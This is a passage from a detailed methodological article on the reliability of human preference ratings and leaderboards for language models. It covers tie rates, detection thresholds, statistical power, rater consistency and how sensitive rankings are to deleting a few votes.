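Real voters differ in this way to some extent. Moondra and colleagues ranked models separately for each language family in Arena votes, and found that Grok 4, one of the top five models overall, fell to 52nd among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages. Some of that drop may be noise, because models with similar scores easily change places. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) estimates how often two groups of voters favour opposite models in the same pair, and reports substantial disagreement on Arena. That estimate needs to be compared with chance, since two groups voting at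 random would also favour opposite models about half the time.

A tie option can help distinguish raters who notice no difference from raters with opposite tastes, who will still choose one output over the other. But raters may also choose a tie when they notice a difference and consider it unimportant. In three datasets of votes from real users, *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that 30–40% of comparisons ended in ties. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on very easy prompts and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. When the researchers ignored ties while updating the models' ratings, predictions of later votes became 1–3% more accurate. This suggests that many ties depend more on the question than on whether the models are equally good.

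Tie rates are easier to interpret if researchers also show raters pairs of identical answers. If raters declare a tie on only 30% of identical pairs, they evidently prefer to pick a side, and a 30% tie rate between two models would not show that they noticed a difference. If they declare a tie on 90% of identical pairs but only 30% of pairs from the two models, they are noticing differences between the models' answers. In that case, a 50% win rate suggests that raters' tastes differ or that the models' strengths cancel out across prompts. Identical pairs also show whether raters favour the answer on the left.

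A "which one differs?" test checks whether raters can detect a difference without asking which answer they prefer. The rater sees three answers, two from one model and one from another, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing succeeds a third of the time, so 118 correct answers in 300 trials (39%) would be hard to attribute to luck. The test works well for sounds and flavours but is harder to use with text, because two exact copies would reveal the odd one out and two fresh answers from the same model usually differ in wording. The researcher therefore has to ask about something specific, such as which answer gets the pan sizes wrong. Success then shows only that raters can find the error when told to look for it. They may overlook it when choosing the answer they prefer, especially if the answer with the error sounds confident.

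### Thresholds for translation

Much of the evidence on detection thresholds for language comes from machine translation, where developers score systems automatically by comparing their output with a human translation. One such score, chrF++, measures the overlap in short sequences of characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100. Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (*No Language Left Behind*, 2022) asked how much chrF++ had to improve before people rated the translations higher. They compared a baseline system with three improved versions in 24 translation directions, using 506 sentences per direction. Raters used a five-point scale to score how well each translation preserved the meaning.

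Costa-jussà and colleagues concluded that people could often detect a gain of 0.5 chrF++ points and could almost always detect a gain of 1 point. These figures are dated, because they describe translation systems from 2022. They are also less certain than they sound, because only 24 of the 37 gains above 0.5 points that the three versions produced came with a statistically significant improvement in human scores. In those 24 cases, the average chrF++ gain was between 2.5 and 3 points, several times the 0.5-point threshold, and human scores rose by only about 0.2 points out of five.

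Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, had far more data: 6,530 pairs of translation systems covering 94 languages. For each size of gap in an automatic score, they took the 300 pairs with the closest gaps and counted how often people ranked the two systems in the same order as the score. They then fitted a curve to the results. For ChrF, a version of the score that counts only characters, the curve gives these values:

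| Gap in ChrF points | Agreement with human ranking |
|---|---|
| 0.54 | 60% |
| 1.00 | 70% |
| 1.28 | 75% |
| 1.63 | 80% |
| 3.05 | 90% |

Agreement at a gap of 1 point is therefore some way short of "almost always". The percentages measure how often the automatic score and human ratings of many sentences put two systems in the same order, not how likely one reader is to prefer one translation. When the two disagree, the automatic score may be wrong, rather than people having missed a difference. BLEU, an older score based on matching words, did not reach 90% agreement at any gap.

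A gain of 2 BLEU points agreed with the human ranking about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when different teams had built the two systems. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that related systems may be easier to compare, whether by people or with automatic scores, because nobody has to weigh one style and set of errors against another. A threshold measured on successive versions of one system may therefore not hold for rival products.

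It may not hold for later systems either. Overall agreement between ChrF and human rankings fell from 76.0% for systems evaluated in 2019–2021 to 61.4% for those from 2022 and 2023. Kocmi and colleagues give possible reasons, including smaller differences between newer systems, more varied test material and a change in the rating procedure. Almost none of the systems in their data were large language models.

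*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) sets a higher threshold, describing gains below 2 chrF++ points as typically imperceptible. It attributes this to a 2015 study, but that study can't have measured chrF++, which dates from 2017. The paper's own test used only 50 sentences per language. In Bengali, raters slightly preferred the original system even though the new one scored 1.98 points higher. With 50 votes and no ties, one side needs at least 33 for a statistically significant result, and a test that small would usually miss a true preference of 60%. The researchers call the test a sanity check, and it gives little reason to choose 2 points over Costa-jussà and colleagues' 0.5.

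### A threshold for recent language models

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could write as someone might have between 1831 and 1930, for instance as an Indian historian in the 1920s. An automated judge compared each answer with real passages from the period and with flawed imitations, and the researchers turned the results into a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer fitted its context. Six people also judged 90 pairs of answers, with two people judging each pair.

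The chance that readers preferred the higher-scoring of two models rose from 50% by five percentage points for every 0.1 difference in the models' average scores. Underwood and colleagues treat 0.11 as the smallest significant difference because at that gap the 95% confidence interval for readers' preference no longer included 50%. But with a gap that small, readers preferred the higher-scoring model only about 55.5% of the time, a d' of 0.2. If the relationship stayed equally steep, they would not prefer it 75% of the time until the gap was about 0.5, half the scale.

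By this standard, readers would barely notice some recent upgrades. On the same measure multiplied by 100, GPT-5.4 scored 68.0 on the writing tasks, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4, so the gaps between them are well under 11 points. GPT-4.1, from 2025, scored 44.0, and its 24-point gap to GPT-5.4 implies that readers would prefer the newer model about 62% of the time. These are projections from a small human test in which the two readers of each pair agreed only 66.7% of the time. They also concern historical imitation, and the models may differ much more visibly on other tasks.

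### Compressed models and new versions

Quantisation, which stores a model's internal numbers with less precision (for example, in 4 bits instead of 16), offers a more natural test of small differences. It makes the model cheaper to run but can damage its answers. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024), fluent speakers of five languages compared answers from a full-precision model with answers from compressed versions of it. For a 4-bit version answering difficult prompts in Japanese, the researchers reported a 16.0% drop in human evaluation but an average drop of only 1.7% on automatic tests. They concluded that automatic tests severely underestimate the damage.

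The two percentages are on different scales. The 1.7% is a drop in benchmark scores, while the 16.0% is a relative drop in win rate. The compressed model won 42% of comparisons, which is 16% less than an even 50%. Raters preferred the original, but by a margin equivalent to about 56 Elo points, and the figures don't show that the compressed model's answers were 16% worse.

Each such result rested on 150 prompts. If every annotator picked a side, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the Japanese figure of 42% is at the edge of what chance could plausibly produce. Marchisio and colleagues reported 30 results of this kind, and one or two would be that far from 50% by chance. The results taken together are stronger evidence than the Japanese figure. On the difficult prompts, the 4-bit version lost in all five languages, with an average win rate of about 45%. On easier prompts,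 its average in the four languages other than English was 48%, too close to 50% to distinguish from no difference.

People may therefore notice damage that barely affects benchmark scores, if the prompts are hard enough to expose it. Marchisio and colleagues encouraged annotators to avoid ties, so some votes were probably guesses. A later study, *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025), found no disproportionate harm to other languages on benchmarks. However, it used no human raters and acknowledges that it could have missed a loss of naturalness.

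Voters also miss some differences between successive versions of a model and notice others. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), an analysis of public Arena data, two versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. But when voters did pick a winner, they were more consistent than the models' scores predicted, as if the gap in scores were 37% larger. For example, yi-large-preview had a 55% chance of beating yi-large based on their scores, but it won 65% of 229 decisive votes.

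This makes sense if two versions share most of their habits. Voters often can't choose between them, but when something does differ, fewer unrelated differences distract from it. In Thurstone's terms, a voter's impressions of the two versions rise and fall together, so the difference between those impressions varies less. The effect is smaller if each tie counts as half a win for each model. Votes between versions are then as one-sided as they would be if the gap were 19% larger.

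### How many votes it takes

A difference too small for most raters to notice can still show up in the total if there are enough votes. Statisticians usually plan for 80% power, an 80% chance that a study will find a statistically significant difference if the difference is real. For a true win rate p close to 50%, with independent votes and the usual 5% significance level, the number required is roughly

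n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 0.25 from the variance of an even vote.

| True win rate | d' | Gap in Elo points | Votes for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 7 | about 19,600 |
| 52% | 0.07 | 14 | about 4,900 |
| 55% | 0.18 | 35 | about 780 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 70 | about 190 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 191 | about 30 |

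Studies often fall short of these numbers. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) examined large sets of human preferences about chat, images and code. It found that most comparisons had margins so small that confirming them would take far more judgements than researchers typically collect. An inconclusive result therefore often reflects too few votes rather than equal models. Even if 500 votes split equally, either model could still be ahead by 30 Elo points.

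Automatic scores need fewer examples than human ratings to detect a difference because they vary less. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) reported that one such score differed significantly in more than half of the pairs of systems whose human ratings did not. But Kocmi and colleagues point out that with a large enough test set, an improvement can be statistically significant even if nobody would notice it.

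### Rare errors and visible changes

Suppose two models write equally well, but on 5% of prompts model A is right where model B is wrong. Raters notice a third of those errors and then choose A. In every other case they guess. They therefore choose A for a good reason on 1.67% of prompts and half the time on the remaining 98.33%, which gives A a win rate of

0.0167 + 0.5 × 0.9833 = 50.8%

Someone who asks 20 questions a day might get, on average, one more wrong answer a day from model B than from model A, even though A leads by only about 6 Elo points. A study would need about 28,000 votes to detect that lead with 80% power. With 1,000 votes, it would find a significant difference only about 8% of the time.

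If raters noticed every error, A would win 52.5% of votes, a lead of 17 Elo points, and about 3,100 votes would be enough to detect it. The lead would be small because on 95% of prompts there is no error to notice.

Suppose instead that the models are equally accurate, but B's developer changes the layout of its answers and 80% of raters prefer the new layout on every prompt. B then leads by about 241 points, which about 20 votes are enough to detect. If we restore A's accuracy advantage and assume that raters always vote against an error they notice, B's lead shrinks only to about 227 points. A visible change to every answer can therefore easily outweigh serious errors in a few of them.

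A tie option would help in the first example if raters used it perfectly. In 1,000 votes, A would win about 17, B would win none and the rest would be ties. Fewer than 500 votes would then usually be enough to show that A was better. But real answers also differ in length, wording and layout, so raters who miss the error will often choose based on one of those differences instead of declaring a tie.

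Using only prompts where A is right and B is wrong can further reduce the number of votes needed. A would win two-thirds of the votes on these prompts, so about 70 votes would give 80% power. Researchers would have to check about 1,400 prompts to find 70 such cases. They would also need a reliable way to tell which answers were correct, because these raters miss two out of three errors.

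## Whether ratings and rankings repeat

The number of votes a ranking needs depends partly on how consistently people vote. If a reader might prefer the long answer to a question about a cake pan on Monday and the short one on Thursday, each vote carries less information about what that reader wants.

### The same rater, twice

The simplest way to test whether ratings repeat is to show a person the same two responses again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes this test, though its main question was whether people like chatbots to use remembered facts about them. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT history, along with personal details. They then compared a response that used those details with one from the same model that didn't. The five-point scale ran from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Because the questions were their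 own, participants had more reason to care about the answers than most paid raters do.

Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 cases (68.0%). They chose the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, but one would expect weaker preferences to be less stable.

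A repeat rate of 68% implies a higher accuracy for each single judgement. Suppose a participant has an underlying preference on every pair and states it with probability p. Suppose also that errors on the two occasions are independent, and equally likely whichever response the participant prefers. The two judgements then match if both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

The solution is p = 0.8, because 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The same calculation gives about 0.85 for the "much better" choices and 0.71 for the "slightly better" ones.

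The 80% estimate of p is rough. Participants had picked a side on all 75 pairs the first time, so an answer of "about the same" the second time counted as a change. In the main data they called 18% of pairs a tie. If they did the same here, about 61 of the repeats had a winner. The 51 matches would then be 83% of those, and p would be about 0.91. But participants who remembered their first answers would have made p look higher than it was. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 57% to 79% for the repeat rate, or 0.69 to 0.88 for p, and the real uncertainty is larger because only ten people supplied all the repeats.

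Errors at this rate shrink the gaps on a leaderboard. Suppose 60% of people prefer model A to model B, and everyone votes for the model they prefer 80% of the time and for the other model otherwise. A then wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of votes. It still ranks above B, but its lead falls from 70 Elo points to 42, and detecting that lead with 80% power takes about 540 votes instead of about 190. Even a model that everybody preferred would win only 80% of votes.

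Unreliable choices also limit how well anyone can predict them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a reward model that predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices, close to the 73.9% that participants themselves repeated. The model could probably still improve, because a repeat compares two noisy judgements while a prediction involves only one. A program that knew every underlying preference would be right about 85% of the time.

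### Noisy preferences or none

The calculation assumes that participants had a preference on every pair, which would make every vote somewhat informative. But a repeat rate of 68% would also arise if they had firm preferences on 36% of pairs, which they always repeated, and flipped a coin on the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. In that case, most votes would contain no information about what the rater wanted.

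A fourth judgement of each pair would help distinguish the two accounts. A third alone wouldn't, because under both accounts all three judgements should match on 52% of pairs. If participants have a real preference on every pair and state it 80% of the time, their four judgements should split two against two on 15% of pairs. If they have firm preferences on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the figure should be 24%.

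In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that developers should identify the type of each answer before combining answers or training on them. They are concerned both with non-attitudes, which are answers people give without having an opinion, and with preferences people form only when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Someone may choose A over B and then score B higher, or respond differently to a 90% survival rate and the equivalent 10% death rate. The paper distinguishes four types of response and suggests how to recognise each.

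| Type | What lies behind the rating | How it shows up | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task requires it | Scores for the same item vary widely over time | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | Scores change with equivalent wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
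| Measurement artefact | A misread response, a misunderstood scale or careless clicking | Scores change with the order of presentation, or obvious failures score well | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real value or taste, perhaps not fully settled | Scores stay stable, fit related views and predict behaviour | Use it for training |

These checks can't detect raters who consistently answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could repeat every score exactly, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values even though they had only read the word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters, or testing statistically whether items work differently for different groups.

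Their evidence includes repeated ratings from PRISM, whose participants scored responses from 1 to 100. One participant saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same accurate explanation of geocaching rules 89 and 15. One person gave a model's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A reply that only repeated the user's prompt scored 47 and 1.

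These examples don't show how common such reversals are, because Ghafouri and colleagues started from pairs of scores that differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 such pairs in which the same participant had responded to near-identical prompts. The response was also the same in only 65 of them, and it came from the same model in only 44. They classified the 44 by hand as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 of the greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, but this result is less informative because the researchers considered the type of content when classifying each case.

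The paper's overall rates are hard to use because they differ widely between two tables at the same similarity cut-off. The main table gives a rate of 20% (the 136 pairs, out of 683 candidates), while a later table gives 55% of 43,933 candidates. PRISM participants scored up to four models' answers to one prompt. If the larger count includes different answers to the same prompt, many of the "inconsistencies" are people giving different scores to different answers.

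The 44 cases also weren't exact repeats. Participants scored responses next to other models' responses, so a plain greeting might deserve a higher score beside three odd ones than beside three warmer ones. The earlier conversation could also differ. One participant scored the reply to a thank-you message 100 and then 50, and the advice before it may have been better the first time. These differences could explain moderate changes in score, but could hardly explain a change from 10 to 100 for a greeting.

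### Harm ratings that change with the wording

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether rewording a request changes its rating, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI model from 0 to 100. Because people rated prompts rather than outputs, the results apply to preference ratings only by analogy. The researchers identified three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 70.8% of the 281 cases where one person had rated both requests in a pair, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other. In 16.7%, they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave a rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

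They also examined whether less consistent raters skew the results. For each person, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. Most people's ratings varied less within themes than in the random sets. The more consistent half rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The paper reports that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts.

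That figure should be read cautiously because nobody in this analysis rated anything twice. Each theme mixes mild and serious requests, so a discerning rater should score them differently and could look inconsistent for doing so. The verdicts came from simulated panels of five raters, with 50 as the dividing line. A group that scores 13 points higher will therefore move some borderline prompts across that line. The appendix reports that 17 prompts changed when the panels came from the consistent half and 11 when they came from the inconsistent half, but it doesn't show how 18.6% follows from those numbers. The analysis shows that the choice of raters can change the verdict, but not that the stricter raters were right.

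Screening raters in advance would not be easy either. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

### What variable choices still reveal

One reply is that the standard models already account for inconsistent choices. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry formulas are both what economists call random-utility models, which represent each choice as a preference plus noise. If someone picks A over B in 75% of settings, they have a weak preference of measurable strength, and a developer can reasonably train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. They object that the formulas would give the same result if the 75% came from the order of the responses or the wording of the question, and would produce a preference strength even for people who have no preference.

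Random votes do less damage than biases that raters share. A rater who votes at random gives each model about half of their votes, which narrows the measured gap between the models and wastes money but doesn't favour either one. Raters who respond to wording, position or layout may all lean the same way, which can put the worse model first.

Developers can measure how often raters repeat their choices at little cost. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters 5–8% of items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. At 50 cents a judgement, repeating 5% of a 10,000-judgement project adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. Those 500 repeats would be enough to estimate a repeat rate near 68% to within about four percentage points. They would be less useful for identifying unreliable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but even with 20 the margin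 of error is about 20 points either way, too wide to distinguish a rater who repeats 68% of choices from one who guesses.

### Agreement between raters

Most studies have no repeats from the same person, so they report how often different people agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer. Two people who guess between two options will agree half the time, so 70% is less impressive than it looks. Chance-corrected measures allow for this. Cohen's kappa, which is the best known for two raters, is

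κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two raters would reach if each kept the same mix of answers but gave them independently. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction to any number of raters, and to scores as well as choices.

Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 pairs, and each chooses the left-hand response half the time. The expected agreement is 50%, so κ = 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. Suppose each rater also chose the longer response in 80 of those pairs. If the researcher labels the responses "longer" and "shorter" instead of "left" and "right", the expected agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% and κ falls to 0.06, even though the raters' judgements are the same. Apart from a shared preference for longer responses, the raters agree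 little more than chance would predict. Readers therefore can't compare κ across studies without knowing which labels the researchers used.

Agreement between raters of recent AI outputs is often modest. In *Chronologic*, agreement among readers of historical imitations was 66.7%. Wang and Deng's figures for dashboards imply that their three annotators were unanimous on about 52 of 99 pairs, so two annotators agreed on about 68% of pairs on average. If all three had chosen at random, they would have been unanimous on about a quarter of pairs.

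Such figures could reflect error as well as differences in what people want. Two people with identical preferences who each report them correctly 80% of the time will agree on only 68% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.36. To separate error from real differences in taste, a study needs to measure how often people repeat their own choices on the same material. If people match their own earlier choices 90% of the time but match each other only 68% of the time, they probably do differ in taste. If both figures are 68%, error alone could explain the disagreement.

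### A study with near-perfect agreement

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), by contrast, reports that when nine people scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, the correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.967 and was never below 0.939. Their intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.996. The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or random error.

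Part of the explanation is that this ICC describes the average of all nine raters. If a single rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With r = 0.967 and k = 9, the formula gives 0.996. It still gives 0.86 when r is only 0.4. An ICC for an average is appropriate if a project will use the average of that many raters, but it overstates the reliability of a dataset with one vote per comparison.

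The responses were also unusual because they came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards. It answered questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning and writing, and half of its answers were 77 characters or shorter. Such a model probably gets some short questions right and fails badly on others, and people easily agree that a correct answer is better than nonsense.

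Two raters' scores correlate more strongly when the responses vary widely in quality, even if the raters are no more careful. Suppose each rater's score contains random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the true quality of the responses has a standard deviation of 27 points, the two raters' scores will correlate at 27²/(27² + 5²) = 0.967. If all the responses come from strong models and the standard deviation of their quality is only 5 points, the same raters' scores will correlate at 0.5.

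Even so, 0.967 is surprisingly high for tasks that include writing, and Tiwari does not say how the annotators were recruited or trained. Two language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored the same responses with a detailed rubric, and their scores correlated with the human averages at only 0.275 and 0.340. On mathematics, LLaMA's correlation was 0.026. Small models are poor judges, but if the answers plainly differed in quality, one would expect the models to recognise many of the failures that nine people all saw. Until someone repeats the study, it is weak evidence about how well people agree on the output of current models.

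An automated judge can give repeatable scores that still differ from human scores. Tiwari ran two judges, LLaMA and Qwen, three times each on every response. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But LLaMA's scores were further from the human scores, which they exceeded by 23 points on average.

### How few votes can change first place

A ranking can be stable even if individual votes are not, because errors partly cancel across thousands of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few deleted votes would change which model ranks first. Testing every possible set of deletions would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models' scores, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry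 scores to check that the order had changed.

Deleting two of the 57,477 votes in a set of Arena data changed the top-ranked model from GPT-4-0125-preview to GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier version of the same model. The earlier version had lost both deleted votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. An upset has a large effect because a vote pulls on a score in proportion to how far the result is from the prediction. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down nine times as hard as a win pulls it up.

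MT-bench's ranking was less sensitive to removing votes. The test has 80 prepared questions, each with a follow-up, and its human votes came from experts. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.74%, before Claude-v1 overtook GPT-4. They suggest that the expert raters and carefully written questions made the ranking more stable.

Huang and colleagues' other results point to simpler explanations. They applied the same method to basketball, which involves no rater's opinion, and reversed the top two NBA teams by deleting 17 of 109,892 games. Rankings that used a language model as the judge were not clearly more or less fragile than those that used people. They also found that a ranking is easier to overturn when the scores are close, and the top two models in the Arena data were two versions of GPT-4.

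The percentage of votes that must be deleted to change a ranking also depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose models A and B meet n times and A's lead is only just statistically significant at the 5% level. A then has about 1.96√n more wins than B, and deleting slightly more than that many of A's wins reverses the order. With 3,355 votes, this takes about 114 deletions, or 3.4% of the total. With 57,477 votes, it takes about 470, or 0.8%. Huang and colleagues count a ranking as robust if they can't change it by deleting 1% of votes, so a ranking from a large dataset can fail their test even when the lead is statistically significant. A leaderboard with many models is more complicated, but the percentages for large and small datasets still aren't directly comparable.

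The counts are also upper bounds, because each method finds a set of votes whose deletion changes the ranking, but not necessarily the smallest such set. On the same Arena data, Huang and colleagues needed two deletions and Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five. On 10,501 votes about web development, Huang and colleagues' method needed 18 deletions and Oyarhoseini and colleagues' method needed 179.

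### Worst cases and ordinary uncertainty

A confidence interval estimates how much a score would vary if Arena collected another batch of votes in the same way. It assumes that the next batch would contain about as many lucky wins and odd upsets as this one, so that they mostly cancel out. Worst-case deletion, by contrast, removes only votes that favour one side, which nobody would expect to happen by chance. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that up to 30 random changes to the votes barely affected the overall order, while changes they had selected for their influence disrupted it.

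Worst-case deletion is useful when a few votes may be unreliable, perhaps because someone clicked carelessly or wanted to promote a model. If two such votes could decide first place, being first is a poor reason to choose a product. The method doesn't show that the two votes were wrong. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to assess them, and it rated both as untypical of what users prefer. But the search had picked those votes because they were damaging losses for the second-place model, and a similar search of the leader's losses would probably also find some odd votes.

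The two approaches often agree. If deleting two votes out of 57,477 swaps two models, their scores are almost certainly too close for a confidence interval to separate. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to end up so far ahead that the two intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes to the data on average, but on several datasets they managed it by changing no more than 5% of the votes.

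### Ranges of ranks

Arena uses overlapping confidence intervals to calculate each model's rank spread, the range of positions it might hold. This range can be wide even when there are plenty of votes, because many models have nearly equal scores. The top 50 models of May 2026 were all within 50 points of each other. If they had been evenly spaced, a model in the middle with a narrow interval of 5 points either side, which takes about 18,500 votes, would have had a range from roughly 16th to 34th place.

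The range doesn't protect a ranking against selective deletion of votes. Huang and colleagues examined rankings that use the ends of the confidence intervals in this way and found cases in which one model was alone in first place until they removed a small fraction of the votes.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, calculate the range of a model's possible ranks by testing it against each of the others. They count only the differences that remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. If, among 10 models, 2 are significantly better than model A and 5 are significantly worse, A's rank is between third and fifth. With nine opponents, the correction requires the clearest difference to have a p-value below about 0.28%, compared with 2.5% for a single test.

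They compared this method with one that resamples the data many times and measures how the ranks vary. In simulations where no two models were equally good, both worked well. When some models were exactly tied, the resampling intervals covered the true ranks only 66% of the time, while the new intervals did so 98% of the time. Ties or near-ties are likely at the top of a crowded leaderboard. If three models are equally good and better than the rest, each has a true rank of "first to third", and its interval has to include all three positions. Resampling tends to give intervals that are too narrow here because it treats a gap that arose by luck as real.

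The 66% figure doesn't apply to Arena's own range, which follows a more cautious rule. The simulations also used numerical scores rather than votes and tested every model on the same items, whereas any given pair of models on Arena rarely answers the same prompt. Neuhof and Benjamini say their method also works for votes if the analyst can estimate the uncertainty of each comparison.

A user may care more about a model's rank on a task the leaderboard doesn't cover than about its overall rank. Neuhof and Benjamini offer a second kind of interval to predict that rank. They compute a range of ranks for each existing task, sort the lower and upper ends, discard the most extreme ones and use the rest to form the interval. The prediction holds only if the new task resembles a random draw from the same pool. On TabArena, a leaderboard that tests 44 models on 51 datasets of tabular data, the settings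 they chose guarantee only a 45% chance that the interval contains the true rank. A stronger guarantee would require wider intervals, which could span much of the leaderboard for a model whose strengths vary from task to task.

### What averaging leaves behind

Two of the equivalent pairs in PluriHarms show that averaging cancels out inconsistencies in people's ratings only when they go in opposite directions. In one pair, both requests asked how to find weaknesses in an app, and 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. The average ratings were still almost identical, at 48.2 and 49.3, because some people rated the first wording higher and others the second. In the pair about the reactor, 24% of people gave ratings that far apart, but people tended to shift in the same direction, so the averages differed by 15 points, at 79.6 and 64.7.

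That gap may not be a mistake, since one version mentioned ignoring alarms and might really have sounded more dangerous. But if the two requests were equivalent, as Ghafouri and colleagues judged, then the wording biased the average, and more raters would not have helped. Suppose that every rater's score is off by a shared amount b, plus a random error with a spread of σ. The typical error of an average of n raters is

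√(b² + σ²/n)

With b = 15 and σ = 30, one rater is typically off by 34 points, the average of nine raters by 18, the average of a hundred by 15.3 and the average of ten thousand by 15.

Agreement statistics don't reveal b either. If all nine raters add 15 points to any response with headings, their scores rise and fall together, and the ICC counts the effect of the headings as a real difference between the responses. On a leaderboard, if all voters shared a preference for headings, it would move the scores without widening the confidence intervals or rank ranges.

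## Experiments that change one attribute of a response

An experiment can reveal a bias that all voters share, such as a preference for headings. The researcher changes one attribute of a response, such as its layout, tone or accuracy, and checks whether people's judgements change.

Existing votes can't show whether people like a particular attribute, because responses usually differ in several attributes at once. An answer full of baking jargon may come from a stronger model that also gets the arithmetic right, so it could win votes despite the jargon. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a training set for reward models. When only one response contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. But when the researchers added jargon to answers themselves, people preferred the version with more jargon in only 20.9% of pairs.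 A developer who saw only the first figure would have concluded that people slightly like jargon. The two sets had different prompts and raters, which may explain part of the reversal.

It is hard to change one attribute of a text without changing others. Turning prose into a list usually removes the words that connect one point to the next, and cautious wording often comes with fewer claims. Researchers mostly use a language model to do the rewriting, and it adds patterns typical of its own writing. Raters who compare an original answer with a rewritten one may be reacting to those patterns.

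Bharadwaj and colleagues dealt with this by having a model rewrite each answer twice. The first rewrite added the attribute, for example by making the answer longer, and the second removed it from that new version. Raters compared the two rewrites, so the model's stylistic tendencies were present in both. This reduces the problem but can't remove it, since even a careful rewrite may add or lose information.

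### Three ways an error can escape a rating

A rater who prefers the wrong answer about the cake pans may have missed the mistake, or noticed it and decided that the baking tips mattered more. She may also have questioned whether the pans match, then believed the answer because of its confident tone. More time or a calculator would help raters who overlook errors, but not those who notice them and don't mind.

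An overall rating doesn't show whether raters missed an error or recognised it but took off little. The average penalty for an error is the share of raters who recognise it multiplied by the average number of points they take off. The average score therefore falls by 0.2 whether a fifth of raters recognise the error and take off a full point each, or all of them recognise it and take off 0.2 each.

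Experiments can partly distinguish raters who miss or misjudge an error from those who overlook it because the layout is good. Raters asked to judge only accuracy have no reason to excuse an error for good layout, so if they accept a wrong answer, they have either missed the error or misjudged it. If they accept more wrong answers when the wording is confident, the tone is part of the reason.

### Which errors lower the score

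Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo examined what overall ratings capture in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them from four language models of 2023 and the rest from people. One group of crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether it contained each of ten types of error:

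- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- claims or offers beyond what a chatbot can do
- repetition
- refusal of a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresentation of information in the request
- self-contradiction

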